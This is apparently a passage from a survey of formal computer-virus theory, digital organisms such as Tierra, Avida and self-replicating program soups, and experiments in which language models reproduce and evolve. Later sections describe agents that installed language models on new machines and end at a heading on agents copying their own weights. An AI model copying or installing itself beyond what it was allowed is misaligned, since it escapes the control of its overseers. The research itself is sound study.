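Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion (2006), in *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective*, restate Adleman's definition for a computer system with a fixed number of programs, r, and a fixed number of data files, d. A program takes the whole system as its input and returns the system as it stands afterwards. For every possible state of the system, one of these conditions must hold:

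```
Injure:    φ_A(p)(r, d) = φ_A(q)(r, d)               for all programs p and q
Infect:    φ_A(p)(r, d) = (ε(r′₁), …, ε(r′ₙ), d′)    for all programs p
Imitate:   φ_A(p)(r, d) = φ_p(r, d)                  for all programs p
```

Here r′ and d′ are the programs and data that p would have left behind without the infection. The rule ε either leaves a program unchanged or replaces it with its infected form.

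In this example, a system holds one number and two programs, ADD, which adds 1 to the number, and DOUBLE, which doubles it. ADD is already infected. An infected program behaves like the original when the number is odd, infects DOUBLE when the number is even, and resets the number to 0 when it reaches 100. The last column shows the case where a user brings an infected copy of DOUBLE on a disk and runs it.

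| Number at the start | Behaviour | After infected ADD runs | After infected DOUBLE runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Imitate | 8, system's DOUBLE clean | 14, system's DOUBLE clean |
| 4 | Infect | 5, system's DOUBLE infected | 8, system's DOUBLE infected |
| 100 | Injure | 0, system's DOUBLE clean | 0, system's DOUBLE clean |

When the number is 7 or 4, the infected programs still do their original jobs. When it is 100, they both do the same thing, regardless of what they did before. Which behaviour occurs depends on the state of the system, not on which program was infected.

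Some functions that copy nothing meet the conditions. If A leaves every program unchanged, it qualifies because it imitates in every state. A function that turns every program into one that erases the disk also qualifies, although most people would call that a Trojan horse.

These definitions also exclude some viruses. Bonfante and colleagues point out that the number of programs is fixed, so a virus cannot add a new file containing itself. It also cannot infect data files or run forever. Adleman knew about the first limitation and suggested that it might be better to study "computer organisms" in general and treat viruses as a special case.

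### A virus for every propagation rule

Bonfante and colleagues treat the virus as a program, v, and separate it from the way it spreads. Let B be a computable rule that takes v and a program p and produces a program B(v, p). They call B the propagation function. Then v is a virus for B if, for every p and every input x,

φ_v(p, x) ≃ φ_B(v,p)(x)

The equation means that running v on p and x gives the same result as running B(v, p) on x. The virus runs as a program on the left side, and B uses the virus's text as data on the right, much as von Neumann's machine both follows its tape and copies it.

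Every computable B has such a virus, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Write a program q that takes three inputs, y, p and x. It works out B(y, p) and runs the result on x.
2. By the recursion theorem, some program v does on every p and x what q does when given v's own text along with p and x.
3. So when v runs on p and x, it works out B(v, p) and runs that on x, as the definition requires.

If f turns any text t into a program that runs B(t, p) on x, then the virus v is a fixed point of f, meaning that v and f(v) behave identically.

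The definition so far does not require v to copy itself. If B(v, p) is p, the equation becomes φ_v(p, x) ≃ φ_p(x), and any program that runs other programs satisfies it. The Python interpreter would be a virus for this B, at least for programs written in Python.

Copying comes in when someone chooses a rule whose result contains v. The recursion theorem then supplies a program for each of these equations, where v·p means the text of v joined to the text of p:

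| Kind of virus | Equation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | φ_v(p₁, …, pₙ) = (v, …, v) | Replaces every program with a copy |
| Attaching | φ_v(p₁, …, pₙ) = (v·p₁, …, v·pₙ) | Joins a copy to every program |
| Organism | φ_v(p) = (v, p) | Adds a copy and leaves p alone |

An overwriting virus is close to a quine, except that it writes its own text over other programs instead of printing it.

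In these examples v reproduces its own text but not the rule B. Bonfante and colleagues note that a copy stuck onto another program may then lie dormant, because nothing in that program starts it. They solve this with a second construction, in which the virus has access to the text of a program for B as well as its own. An infected program can then satisfy

φ_B(v,p)(q) = φ_p(B(v, q))

When the infected form of p receives another program, q, it infects q and then runs p on the result. The infected q does the same to the next program it receives. The construction needs two fixed points, one for B and one for v.

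### Viruses that mutate

In 2004, Zuo and Zhou gave the first formal definition of mutation in this tradition by adding a version number to Adleman's function. The infected form of a program then depends on both the program and the version number, which goes up by one with each infection.

Bonfante and colleagues get the same effect from a generator, a program that turns each whole number i into a different virus, Gen(i). It can always make the texts different, because one can pad a program with material that has no effect, such as blank lines. Each virus has access to the generator's text and to its own number, so one possible family is

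φ_Gen(i)(p, x) = Gen(i + 1)

Version 5 outputs version 6, which outputs version 7. The family corresponds to one of Cohen's viral sets, since each member produces another member. The versions can also behave differently.

This is a narrow kind of mutation, because the generator fixes every version in advance. If an accident changes one letter of Gen(5), the equation no longer applies to the altered program. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, can pass on accidental changes to its tape.

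### What the equation gains and loses

The fixed-point definition includes a victim, p, which Cohen's formal definition does not. It also provides a way to construct the virus, since anyone who has a program for B can compute v. Adleman's definition only lists conditions on A, and Bonfante and colleagues complain that theorists rarely show that any function satisfies the conditions they state.

The price is that a function has only an input and an output. Cohen required the copy to appear on squares outside the original, at a later time, after the machine's head had visited them. None of this survives:

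- **Place.** If v runs and the result is (v, p), the equation does not reveal whether the v in the result is a new copy or the original file.
- **Time.** A program that makes a thousand copies of itself and deletes them before stopping computes the same function as one that does nothing. A program that fills the disk with copies and never stops has no output at all, so the equation cannot distinguish it from an empty loop.
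- **Number.** The result may contain v many times, once or never.

Bonfante and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with a virus that only swaps programs. In the earlier system, it would exchange ADD and DOUBLE, so that a user who asked for one got the other. They use this virus to show that their definition covers more than Adleman's. The infected programs do not injure, because they still do different jobs, and they do not imitate, because the swap changes the result. They do not infect either, because infection can only replace ADD with ADD itself or its infected form, not with DOUBLE. But this virus copies nothing, so the example supports Adleman's definition more than it counts against it.

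Bonfante and colleagues concede that their definition includes programs that hardly anyone would call viruses. For one choice of B, every program is a virus. Let B(v, p) be the program v with p already filled in as its first input. Running B(v, p) on x is then the same as running v on p and x, which is all the definition requires. They count this case among the very rare positive results on virus detection, but the detector succeeds only because it can always answer "yes". For other choices of B, detection is harder than the halting problem.

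Cohen's formal definition is similarly broad, as the HELLO machine showed, and neither definition requires the copy to run. Cohen added this requirement in 1992, when he defined a worm as a virus whose copies the machine later interprets. For a viral set, this means that M must later return to its starting state with its head on the first symbol of the new sequence. The toy machine that wrote a B after an A and then stopped has viruses but no worms. This definition makes worms a kind of virus, although Cohen had earlier treated the two as separate.

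van Zelst (2008), in *Modeling Computer Viruses*, calls Adleman's theory the most convincing one so far and adds a simple operating system to it. A control rule looks at the current state of the computer and picks the next program to run. That program turns the state into a new one, and the rule looks again. This restores the order of events, at least between one program and the next, and it settles whether a copy ever runs.

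### Names and observers

van Zelst's complaint that a standard Turing machine has no "other" program to infect is at least ten years older. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998), in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*, made it along with several more. They accept that a Turing machine can represent any computable theory of viruses. Their objection is that the standard model leaves out the things that make infection a problem.

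Defining viruses as fixed points of computable functions leaves out program names, limits on time and memory, and the observer. People run programs by name, and a harmful program can exploit this by calling itself `dir`, the usual command for listing files. Some viruses do damage just by using up time and memory, which makes no difference to a machine with an infinite tape. If a definition considers only a program's result, an infection either leaves the result unchanged and does not matter, or makes it wrong and is not hidden, but real viruses cause trouble because users cannot check everything.

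The complaints about time and observers apply fully to Adleman's model, but the one about other programs doesn't apply, because the model takes a list of other programs as input.

Thimbleby and colleagues start from the complete state of a computer, including a table that links names to programs. They call two states similar if a check too quick to cover the whole computer finds no difference. This similarity is not transitive, since state a may look like b, and b like c, while a and c are visibly different.

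They then define a virus by comparing a clean computer with an infected one. The two computers look alike, and for most inputs, running a certain named program on each gives results that also look alike. But after most sequences of further commands, a difference appears. Finally, running that program on two similar computers usually leaves them related in the same way, through some name that both already had.

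On this account, asking whether a program is a virus makes sense only if the clean version is specified. Comparing the two versions does not show which one is clean. Thimbleby and colleagues imagine a hacker who complains that the real login program is an impostor and that the hacker's own is genuine.

This definition captures concealment better than any of the earlier ones, but it requires a virus to be hidden and to eventually cause trouble. Cohen's compression virus asks the user's permission, so it is not hidden and would probably not qualify. A virus that spread silently and never had a noticeable effect would not qualify either. The definition is also unfinished, because Thimbleby and colleagues leave the exact meaning of its phrase "for most" to later research.

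### What the surroundings supply

None of these definitions measures how much of the copying the virus does itself. *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* (Webster and Malcolm, 2007) classifies reproducers by whether they supply their own description and whether they supply the mechanism that turns the description into offspring. An affordance is an action that one thing makes possible for another, as a tree lets an animal climb to safety.

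| | Supplies the whole mechanism | Needs help with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplies its own description** | Type I: von Neumann's machine, Langton's loop | Type II: a virus that infects bacteria |
| **Needs help with the description** | Type III: a compiler, given its own source code | Type IV: a photocopied page |

They apply this to a simple computer virus that finds the file it is stored in, copies its own text from there and adds the copy to another program. The virus's class depends on what they include in the model. If the only other thing in the model is the store of files, and the operating system's functions count as laws of nature, the virus needs help only to find its own text, so it belongs in the same class as the compiler. If the operating system counts as a separate thing, reading and writing files become the operating system's actions, and the virus belongs in the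 same class as the photocopied page.

Webster and Malcolm accept that a reproducer's class depends on the model chosen, and suggest that this can be useful, since a virus that depends more on outside help gives a monitor more calls to watch. But the classes then describe models of reproducers rather than the reproducers themselves. A virus that carried its own text, as a quine does, would move to the top row under either model because it would no longer have to look for its file, though it would still need the operating system to write the copy. The dispute over how much a reproducer must do for itself therefore becomes a dispute over which outside help to treat as a law of nature.

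They also conjecture that every reproducer that needs help must at some point form a combination with its surroundings that needs none, such as a virus together with the bacterium it has entered. This seems right but not very informative, since one can usually enlarge the combination until it needs no outside help.

### Separating the virus from the infected program

*Computer Viruses: The Abstract Theory Revisited* (Gladychev, 2020) gives a counterexample to the natural reading of B(v, p) as the infected form of p. Suppose a virus v infects every program in a system by attaching itself to the end of each one, and one of those programs, p₁, deletes all the files. Running v by itself leaves a system full of infected programs. Running the infected form of p₁ deletes all the files before the virus code starts, so there is nothing left to infect. The definition requires v and B(v, p₁) to give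 the same result, so B(v, p₁) cannot be the infected form of p₁.

This refutes the reading, but the theorem still holds. If B is the rule for attaching a virus to the end of a program, some v still satisfies the equation. But when v is given p₁, it must first perform the same deletion as p₁, so it is not the virus that Gladychev describes.

His revision specifies the virus and the infected form separately. For a virus that runs before its victim, j, the infected form satisfies

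φ_i(j)(d, p) = φ_j(φ_v(d, p))

where i(j) is the infected form, d the data files and p the programs. Running the infected program is the same as running the virus on the system and then running j on whatever the virus leaves. A separate rule states which targets the virus chooses and what it does to them. The recursion theorem still supplies v.

The separation makes it possible to define viruses that the earlier equations described poorly. A companion virus leaves its victim's text unchanged but takes its place, so a user who tries to run the victim runs the virus first. Bonfante and colleagues have an equation for this, but a single file containing both programs would also satisfy it. Gladychev requires the infected form to hold only something like a file path to the victim, so the two must be in separate files. He also defines viruses in documents and in source code, which work only if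 the system contains a suitable interpreter or compiler.

Gladychev covers only infection, not the other behaviours Adleman allowed. He still models a system as a list of files, with no users or networks, so his model lacks most of what Thimbleby and colleagues asked for.

### Does an agent that changes no program infect anything?

The agents in Air and colleagues' experiment installed a language model on each new machine, along with the software to run it. If an agent does this only by adding files and leaves the existing programs unchanged, Cohen's informal definition does not count it as a virus, because his viruses infect programs by modifying them. Adleman's definition cannot describe the event, because his system cannot represent an added program.

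The organism equation of Bonfante and colleagues, φ_v(p) = (v, p), fits much better. But the definition still assigns p an infected form, B(v, p), which in this case is a program that outputs v and p. No such program exists on the machine, and p is unchanged. Gladychev includes a "duplicator" virus that adds copies of itself as new files, and in his equations the infected form of every target is v. His table of virus classes has a dash in the entry for how a duplicator modifies its victim.

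Thimbleby and colleagues write that infection can mean creating a program as well as modifying one, and they do not separate worms from viruses. But their formula requires the infected name to exist already on both computers, so it excludes a copy installed under a new name, which has no clean program to resemble.

The phrase would make sense if p stood for the whole machine, which the agent would infect by turning it into one that also runs the agent. But an engineer who installs a web server changes a machine in the same way, so "infects" would mean only "installs something on".

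It seems better to drop p, which leaves an organism in Adleman's sense, with the added condition from Cohen's definition of worms that the copy must also run. This describes the agent without inventing a program for it to infect.

The choice also affects defences. Thimbleby and colleagues suggest a computer on which no program can change what an existing name refers to, so a virus could infect only names it had created. That would protect every program already on the machine, but an agent that needs only new names could still install itself. To stop it, the machine would have to restrict which new programs anyone can add and start.

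## Digital organisms and language models that evolve

An agent that installs exact copies of itself on new machines can spread, but it cannot evolve by natural selection. For that, a population has to meet three conditions, which *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* lists as replication, heritable variation and differential fitness:

1. Its members reproduce.
2. They differ from one another, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' differences.
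3. Some of these inherited differences cause their carriers to leave more offspring.

Exact copying meets only the first condition. Suppose a program copies itself exactly onto a fast computer and a slow one. The copy on the fast computer will probably leave more descendants, but they inherit only the program, which is identical in every copy.

Selection can still act briefly if the population starts with two different programs. If one doubles its numbers every hour and the other triples its numbers, the second outnumbers the first by about 58 to 1 after ten hours. Selection stops once the faster program has crowded out the slower one, because exact copying produces no new variants.

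The conditions do not mention what does the copying. A population of replicators could therefore meet all three even if the host copied everything.

### Tierra and its parasites

Most software evolves poorly because almost any random change stops it working. The biologist Thomas Ray therefore designed a computer whose machine language made programs less likely to break when changed at random, and simulated it on an ordinary computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) named the simulated computer Tierra. He simulated it partly for safety, because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs are only data to the real computer.

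Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and each program occupies a block of it. Every program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns. Ray compares memory to living space and processor time to energy. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, generally the oldest and those that have made the most errors. A program that copies itself quickly can therefore leave more offspring before it dies.

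Tierra creates variation by deliberately introducing errors. It flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions run, and a bit in a new copy about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally run slightly wrong, for example by adding two instead of one.

Ray wrote the first program by hand. It has 80 instructions and reproduces in four steps:

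1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts their addresses to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the copy a processor of its own, and then starts on another copy.

Tierra's instructions use patterns instead of the numerical addresses found in most machine languages. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 leads to the nearest 1110, its complement, even if that pattern is inside another program. Programs cannot write in one another's blocks of memory, but they can read and run the code there.

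This rule made parasites possible. The ancestor marks its end with 1110 and the start of its copying code with 1100. A single bit flip can turn the second marker into 1110 as well. The mutant's search for its own end then stops too early, and its offspring gets only the first 45 instructions, which do not include the copying code.

The 45-instruction program is a parasite that cannot reproduce alone. If an 80-instruction program is close enough in memory, the parasite's search for copying code finds it there. The parasite's processor then runs that code with the parasite's own location and length, which produces another parasite. The parasite does not directly harm its host, although the two compete for memory. It is a hard case for the definition of self-reproduction because its own processor does the copying with another program's instructions.

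Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes an arms race that followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. Other programs became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite's processor ran their copying code, the code replaced the parasite's location and length with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor made hyper-parasites from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction.

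In another run, a program evolved a time-saving trick that human programmers also use. After copying each instruction, the ancestor checks whether it has finished. The later program copied three instructions between checks.

Ray designed the ancestor, the faults and the rule that let programs run one another's code, but not the parasites or the faster loop. Tierra also meets the three conditions with programs that direct their own copying. Ray considered a system living if it could replicate itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, meaning that it kept producing structures nobody had designed into it. He thought computer viruses and worms met the first requirement but were unlikely ever to meet the second.

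### Avida and the limits of copying errors

In Tierra, a successful program can spread through the whole memory and quickly reduce the population's variety. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, by Adami and Brown, describes a grid with one program on each square. A new program replaces the oldest one in its parent's immediate neighbourhood, so improvements spread gradually and different kinds of program coexist for longer.

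Avida also rewards programs for doing calculations. Adami and Brown started with programs that could only copy themselves and gave them an average of 30 units of processor time per turn. A program could earn 7 extra units for reading or writing a number, 30 for writing back a number it had just read, and 100 for writing the sum of two numbers. A program with more time could copy itself sooner. At some mutation rates, every run produced a population that could add.

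At very high mutation rates, errors hit a program faster than it could copy itself, so it could no longer pass on its information. Biologists call this the error catastrophe. Evolution therefore needs some copying errors, but not so many that the information is lost.

The experimenters chose which calculations to reward, so the selection was partly artificial. But the programs copied themselves, and a reward mattered only because it led to more offspring.

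A handwritten ancestor may be unusually good at evolving. To test this, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated three billion random Avida programs. Only 170 could reproduce and have offspring that also reproduced. The researchers let each of these evolve for 1,000 generations. Most more than doubled their fitness, but about 3% did not, and the researchers call these evolutionarily sterile. That label may be too strong, because a program that already copies itself quickly has less room to improve.

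The handwritten ancestor was worse at evolving new abilities than the random programs. All 58 random replicators of the same length, 15 instructions, evolved at least one rewarded logical operation in at least one of ten runs. The handwritten program did so in only one run, and none of the 58 did worse overall.

Many of the random replicators did not copy themselves exactly, even when the experimenters turned off all mutations. Their instructions produced offspring of a different length, which could then reproduce. LaBar and colleagues call these programs "proto-replicators". A proto-replicator never makes another instance of itself, so it is not a self-reproducer in the strict sense, but it starts a line of replicators and evolution can begin with it.

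### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray supplied Tierra's first replicator, and Avida's designers usually supply one too. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each and treated every string as a program. Their language has ten instructions, which move two heads along a string, change a byte, copy a byte from one head to the other, or form loops. Byte values that don't match an instruction do nothing.

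In each round, the researchers paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for up to 8,192 steps, and separated the two halves. A string could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran, but nothing in the system rewarded copying.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One replicator was a short loop that copied a byte on each pass while its two heads moved in opposite directions. It therefore wrote its copy backwards, but the copy matched the original because the loop was a palindrome.

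These replicators were rarely present at the start. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped the runs after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over 3 of 1,000 runs. When they added one handwritten replicator to the starting soup, replicators took over 22% of runs. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations as with them. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

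Some of the same researchers later revised part of this explanation. The 2024 experiments had detected replicators only after they took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can identify a single replicator. It runs a program next to random bytes, runs the result next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five rounds. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive consistently in repeated trials. The researchers then compared the soup with generating programs at random.

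| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Strings interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

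The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one string apart, the distance needed to copy a whole string to its partner.

Interaction finds replicators about six times faster than completely random search, but random search with a suitable mixture of bytes is faster still. The soup's advantage may therefore come mostly from making instructions more common. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find replicators, although a replicator needs it to spread. However, the comparison favors random search, because the researchers chose the better mixtures knowing which bytes were instructions.

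The choice of language also affects how long a replicator must be. A single instruction copies a byte, so a replicator can be very short. In a variant of the language Forth that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested, one byte is enough, because it encodes an instruction that copies that same byte into the partner string. Here the interpreter does nearly all the copying, as the rule does for Doubrovinski's catalyst cell.

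The researchers also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest replicator they could write in it took 60 bytes, and none arose in billions of executions. None arose in a variant where a replicator needed only 25 bytes, either. The length of the shortest replicator may explain why none arose, but two related languages are not enough to show that.

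*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter in the 2024 experiments is fixed, so evolution can change the programs but not the rules for running them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* contrasts this setup with von Neumann's grid, whose rules are simpler and more general, so the replicator itself has to contain the constructor.

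### Spafford on whether computer viruses are alive

Computer viruses copy themselves on real computers, and in 1994 Spafford asked whether this made them a form of artificial life. He compared them with nine properties of living things. Viruses did well on several, since they store a representation of themselves, interact with their surroundings, keep working under many different conditions, stop working if someone removes a part, and increase in number. His main objections concerned three other properties.

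The first was reproduction. Spafford argued that the computer, not the virus, does the copying. He compared a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build the photocopier and use it to copy the blueprints, but nobody would say that the blueprints had reproduced themselves.

The second was metabolism. A virus seems to use the computer's energy, but most computers of the time used the same amount whether they were running a virus, a game or nothing.

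The last was evolution. Many viruses had variants, but programmers had written them, usually to avoid detection or do different damage. Polymorphic viruses changed their own code without changing what it did, but a person had designed the pattern of changes. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined to form new infections, which usually could not reproduce.

Spafford concluded that computer viruses were not alive and that nobody could make them so without drastically changing the definition of life. His argument about evolution is the strongest, and Ray had reached the same view. His argument about the agent is too broad, because it would also rule out Tierra's programs, which do nothing until a simulated processor runs them. DNA cannot copy itself without a cell's machinery either. The argument therefore counts against calling the code alone alive, but not necessarily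 against calling the code and its machinery alive as a system.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Hintze asked in November 2026 whether language models could meet a Darwinian definition of life. He took the biochemist Gerald Joyce's definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", and dropped the word "chemical". He then compared five ways a model might reproduce.

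| Mode | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights | None | A file copy |
| Genome | A string of text | Errors when the model outputs the string | Training a small model |
| Weights as genome | The weights | Random changes made during copying | A file copy |
| Teaching | A string of text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors when the model outputs the string | Days of processor time |
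| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | A round of further training |

Copying the weight file takes little computation because it needs no training. A model with 0.6 billion weights takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can copy in seconds. Storage and network software detects nearly all errors and corrects them or sends the data again, so every copy has the same weights. This leaves no variation in the weights for selection to act on. An agent's prompt and notes may still differ between copies, but Hintze considers only the model.

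He ran experiments on the three modes in the middle of the table.

### A genome that trains its own child

In the genome mode, a short Python program serves as the genome. The cycle goes as follows:

1. A host program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome, and the genome writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The trainer builds a new language model and trains it to respond to a fixed phrase with the full text of the genome.
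3. The box gives the trained model the phrase and samples its output one byte at a time.
4. The box runs this output as the genome of the next generation.

Like von Neumann's tape, the genome is both instructions and data. The trainer corresponds to the constructor, the trained model to the copier, and the box to the controller. The box samples the output at random from the model's predictions, so it sometimes produces a wrong byte, which is a mutation.

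Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long, and the rest of the code. Hintze followed the genome for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and none of the others worked. To test whether harmless mutations could be inherited, he added comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

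To test selection, Hintze used a deliberately bad copier: only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome had 48 comment lines that acted as genes. The trainer read them to set the model's size, the learning rate and other training settings, so a mutation could change these settings a little without breaking the program.

The population had 100 places, and each model received the same computing budget, B. Training cost C and each offspring cost R, so a working model produced

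k = ⌊(B − C) / R⌋

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, in trillions of arithmetic operations, the ancestor produced 24. The box then drew the next 100 at random from everyone's offspring. A genome could therefore do better by training more cheaply or by copying itself more accurately.

Among working models, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. The population nearly died out at first, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. Two mutations explain the recovery. Each disabled two genes by deleting a line break. One mutation made the model slightly larger, and the other raised its learning rate. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

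In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by how little training they did, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later. A measure of reproductive success therefore has to count offspring that can themselves reproduce.

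Another experiment followed a single line of descent and selected for copies that were accurate and needed little computation. The computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. As the lineage adapted, it lost its attention layer, the part of the model that relates each byte to the bytes before it, and its members were hardly language models any more. A table of which byte belongs in each position was enough to reproduce the genome.

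Hintze also put a 64-letter controller for a simple game in a genome. The controller had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The trainer randomly changed some of the controller's letters in the training data, so the model learned to vary the controller while copying the rest of the genome accurately. The controller's score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. But the box scored the controllers and picked the best ones, so this was closer to breeding than to natural selection.

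Parts of a genome that did not affect selection gradually decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts, and its first model could answer questions about all of them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered only 84 correctly.

The box also blocked each genome from reading its parent's model file, so a child could not simply copy the weights. Without this restriction, a genome that copied the file would skip training and make no errors. It would probably take over, and evolution would stop.

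### Weights as the genome

In the second experiment, the child inherits the weights directly. The box samples a program from the model, and this program copies the model's weights, randomly changes some of them, and saves the result as the child. An error in the program's text can affect how it makes the child, but the child does not inherit the text. It produces its own program from the altered weights.

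Hintze used the block-catching game again. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and the working models improved on average to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. The copying code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 bytes, so most mutations that changed the program damaged its ability to reproduce.

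Twelve populations at that rate survived by switching off their own mutation. In each, nearly every working model produced a program with a `#` in the middle of the line that changed the weights. The `#` turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. Such a model has an immediate advantage because none of its children has a fatal mutation, but its descendants can no longer improve. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations in that test died out.

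Evolution had thus turned a model that mutated its weights into one that copied its weight file unchanged. Hintze argues that selection generally favours accurate copying, even when errors would help in the long run. In living things, the resources that accurate copying requires and the effects of chance keep the mutation rate above zero, but in a program a single-character error can reduce it to zero.

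But these results come from a very small model, with 10,761 weights, and a mutation method that changed weights regardless of what they did. In the genome experiment, the controller improved because only its letters varied often. A replicator that protected its copying ability while varying other weights might do better, but Hintze leaves open whether such a replicator is possible.

### Teaching a child

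The models in these experiments encoded little besides their own genomes. Hintze's third experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a real language model with 0.6 billion weights. It was too small to write a working genome, so he first trained it to output one.

When the box runs this genome, the parent generates a large amount of text without a prompt. A new model with random weights then learns to match the parent's next-token predictions on that text. It also occasionally trains on the genome.

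The child learned the genome well. With about a billion tokens of training, most of its offspring genomes worked. It learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured this on seven standard tests with

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

For example, chance is 25% on a test with four choices per question. If the parent scores 55% and the child 35%, the child has recovered one third of the parent's margin over chance. Average recovery was roughly one third after two billion tokens. The child did best on text like the parent's own samples and was more likely to lose facts that the parent predicted with less confidence.

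More training would help, but perhaps not enough. The curve that best fits Hintze's data levels off at a recovery of about 0.41, but a straight line fits about as well, so the data do not show where the improvement would end. He measured only one generation and expects each further generation to lose more.

Training the child on two billion tokens took about two days on an H200 data-centre processor, or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one such card, so he did not test selection in this mode. The smallest model that wrote a working genome in his tests had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model he used for teaching.

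### Inheriting what a parent has learned

The last mode, which Hintze did not test, would copy the weights and then fine-tune the copy, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. The child would inherit both the weights and the texts, and the texts could change from one generation to the next.

If a model learned to write better code through fine-tuning, its weights would change, and a copy of those weights would have the same skill from the start. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired traits, or Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The standard example is a blacksmith whose children are born with strong arms because his work strengthened his own. This hardly ever happens in animals, because exercise does not change the genes they pass on.

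Von Neumann's machine does not pass on acquired traits, but Laing's self-inspecting machine would. In Hintze's genome mode, training shapes each child's weights, but the child passes on only the text. Copying the weights would also pass on what the model has learned.

This mode avoids the main problems of the others because the offspring keeps the parent's knowledge without having to relearn it, and fine-tuning changes the weights much more usefully than random mutation does. Hintze calls it "Lamarckian self-modification" and says that it therefore would not count as life under the Darwinian definition. This does not seem to follow, because the three conditions require heritable variation but do not require it to be random or to come from copying errors. A population would meet all three if models fine-tuned on different texts left different numbers of copies and those copies inherited the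 fine-tuned weights.

### Does the host do too much of the work?

Hintze concludes that his replicators meet the Darwinian definition in the same way as viruses and digital organisms. One objection is that the host carries out most of the replication. It runs each genome, samples each model and starts the next generation. PyTorch, a large software library, supplies the training method, so the 1,791-byte genome only has to call it.

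This does not affect the conclusion that the models evolved. In the population experiment, they reproduced, their offspring inherited mutations, and two of those mutations spread because they led to more working offspring. The experiment used only one population, but Hintze could trace both mutations through it. The three conditions would hold even if the box had done all the copying.

Hintze also has to show that his models copy themselves, because he excludes bus schedules from life on the grounds that they evolve without doing so. He argues that the box treats every organism alike, never inspects a genome and never determines what an offspring will be. This is true of the population experiment, but not of the block-catching one, where the box read the controller in each genome and selected the best.

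The change in copying accuracy is better evidence. In an ordinary evolutionary program, the programmer sets one mutation rate for every candidate. In Hintze's population, the share of exact copies rose because the genomes came to train better copiers, while the box kept sampling in the same way. The organisms therefore did at least part of the copying. By contrast, the one-byte Forth replicator contributes only the choice of an instruction to its copying.

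Joyce's definition also requires life to be self-sustaining, which is harder to show for the models. Hintze replies by comparing them to viruses, which also depend on a host. But biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, so the comparison does not settle whether the models are. Viruses also find new cells without anyone's help, whereas Hintze's models stop reproducing if nobody runs the box. The experiments did not test whether a lineage could be autonomous enough to find and keep a host for itself.

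Joyce's definition applies to a system, so the result depends on what the system includes. If it includes the box, Python and PyTorch, it contains nearly everything it needs to reproduce, but still needs a computer and electricity. The living thing would then be the whole arrangement, most of which never changes, and the language model would be only one part of it. If the system is only the model and its genome, it can evolve when someone supplies the right host, but it does not sustain itself.

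## Agents that copy their own weights

Hintze's models reproduced only while someone ran the box for them. Other researchers have tested whether an agent can itself install its model and harness on another computer and start them there. The success rates are hard to compare because the researchers count different events as a copy.

### What the tests count as a copy

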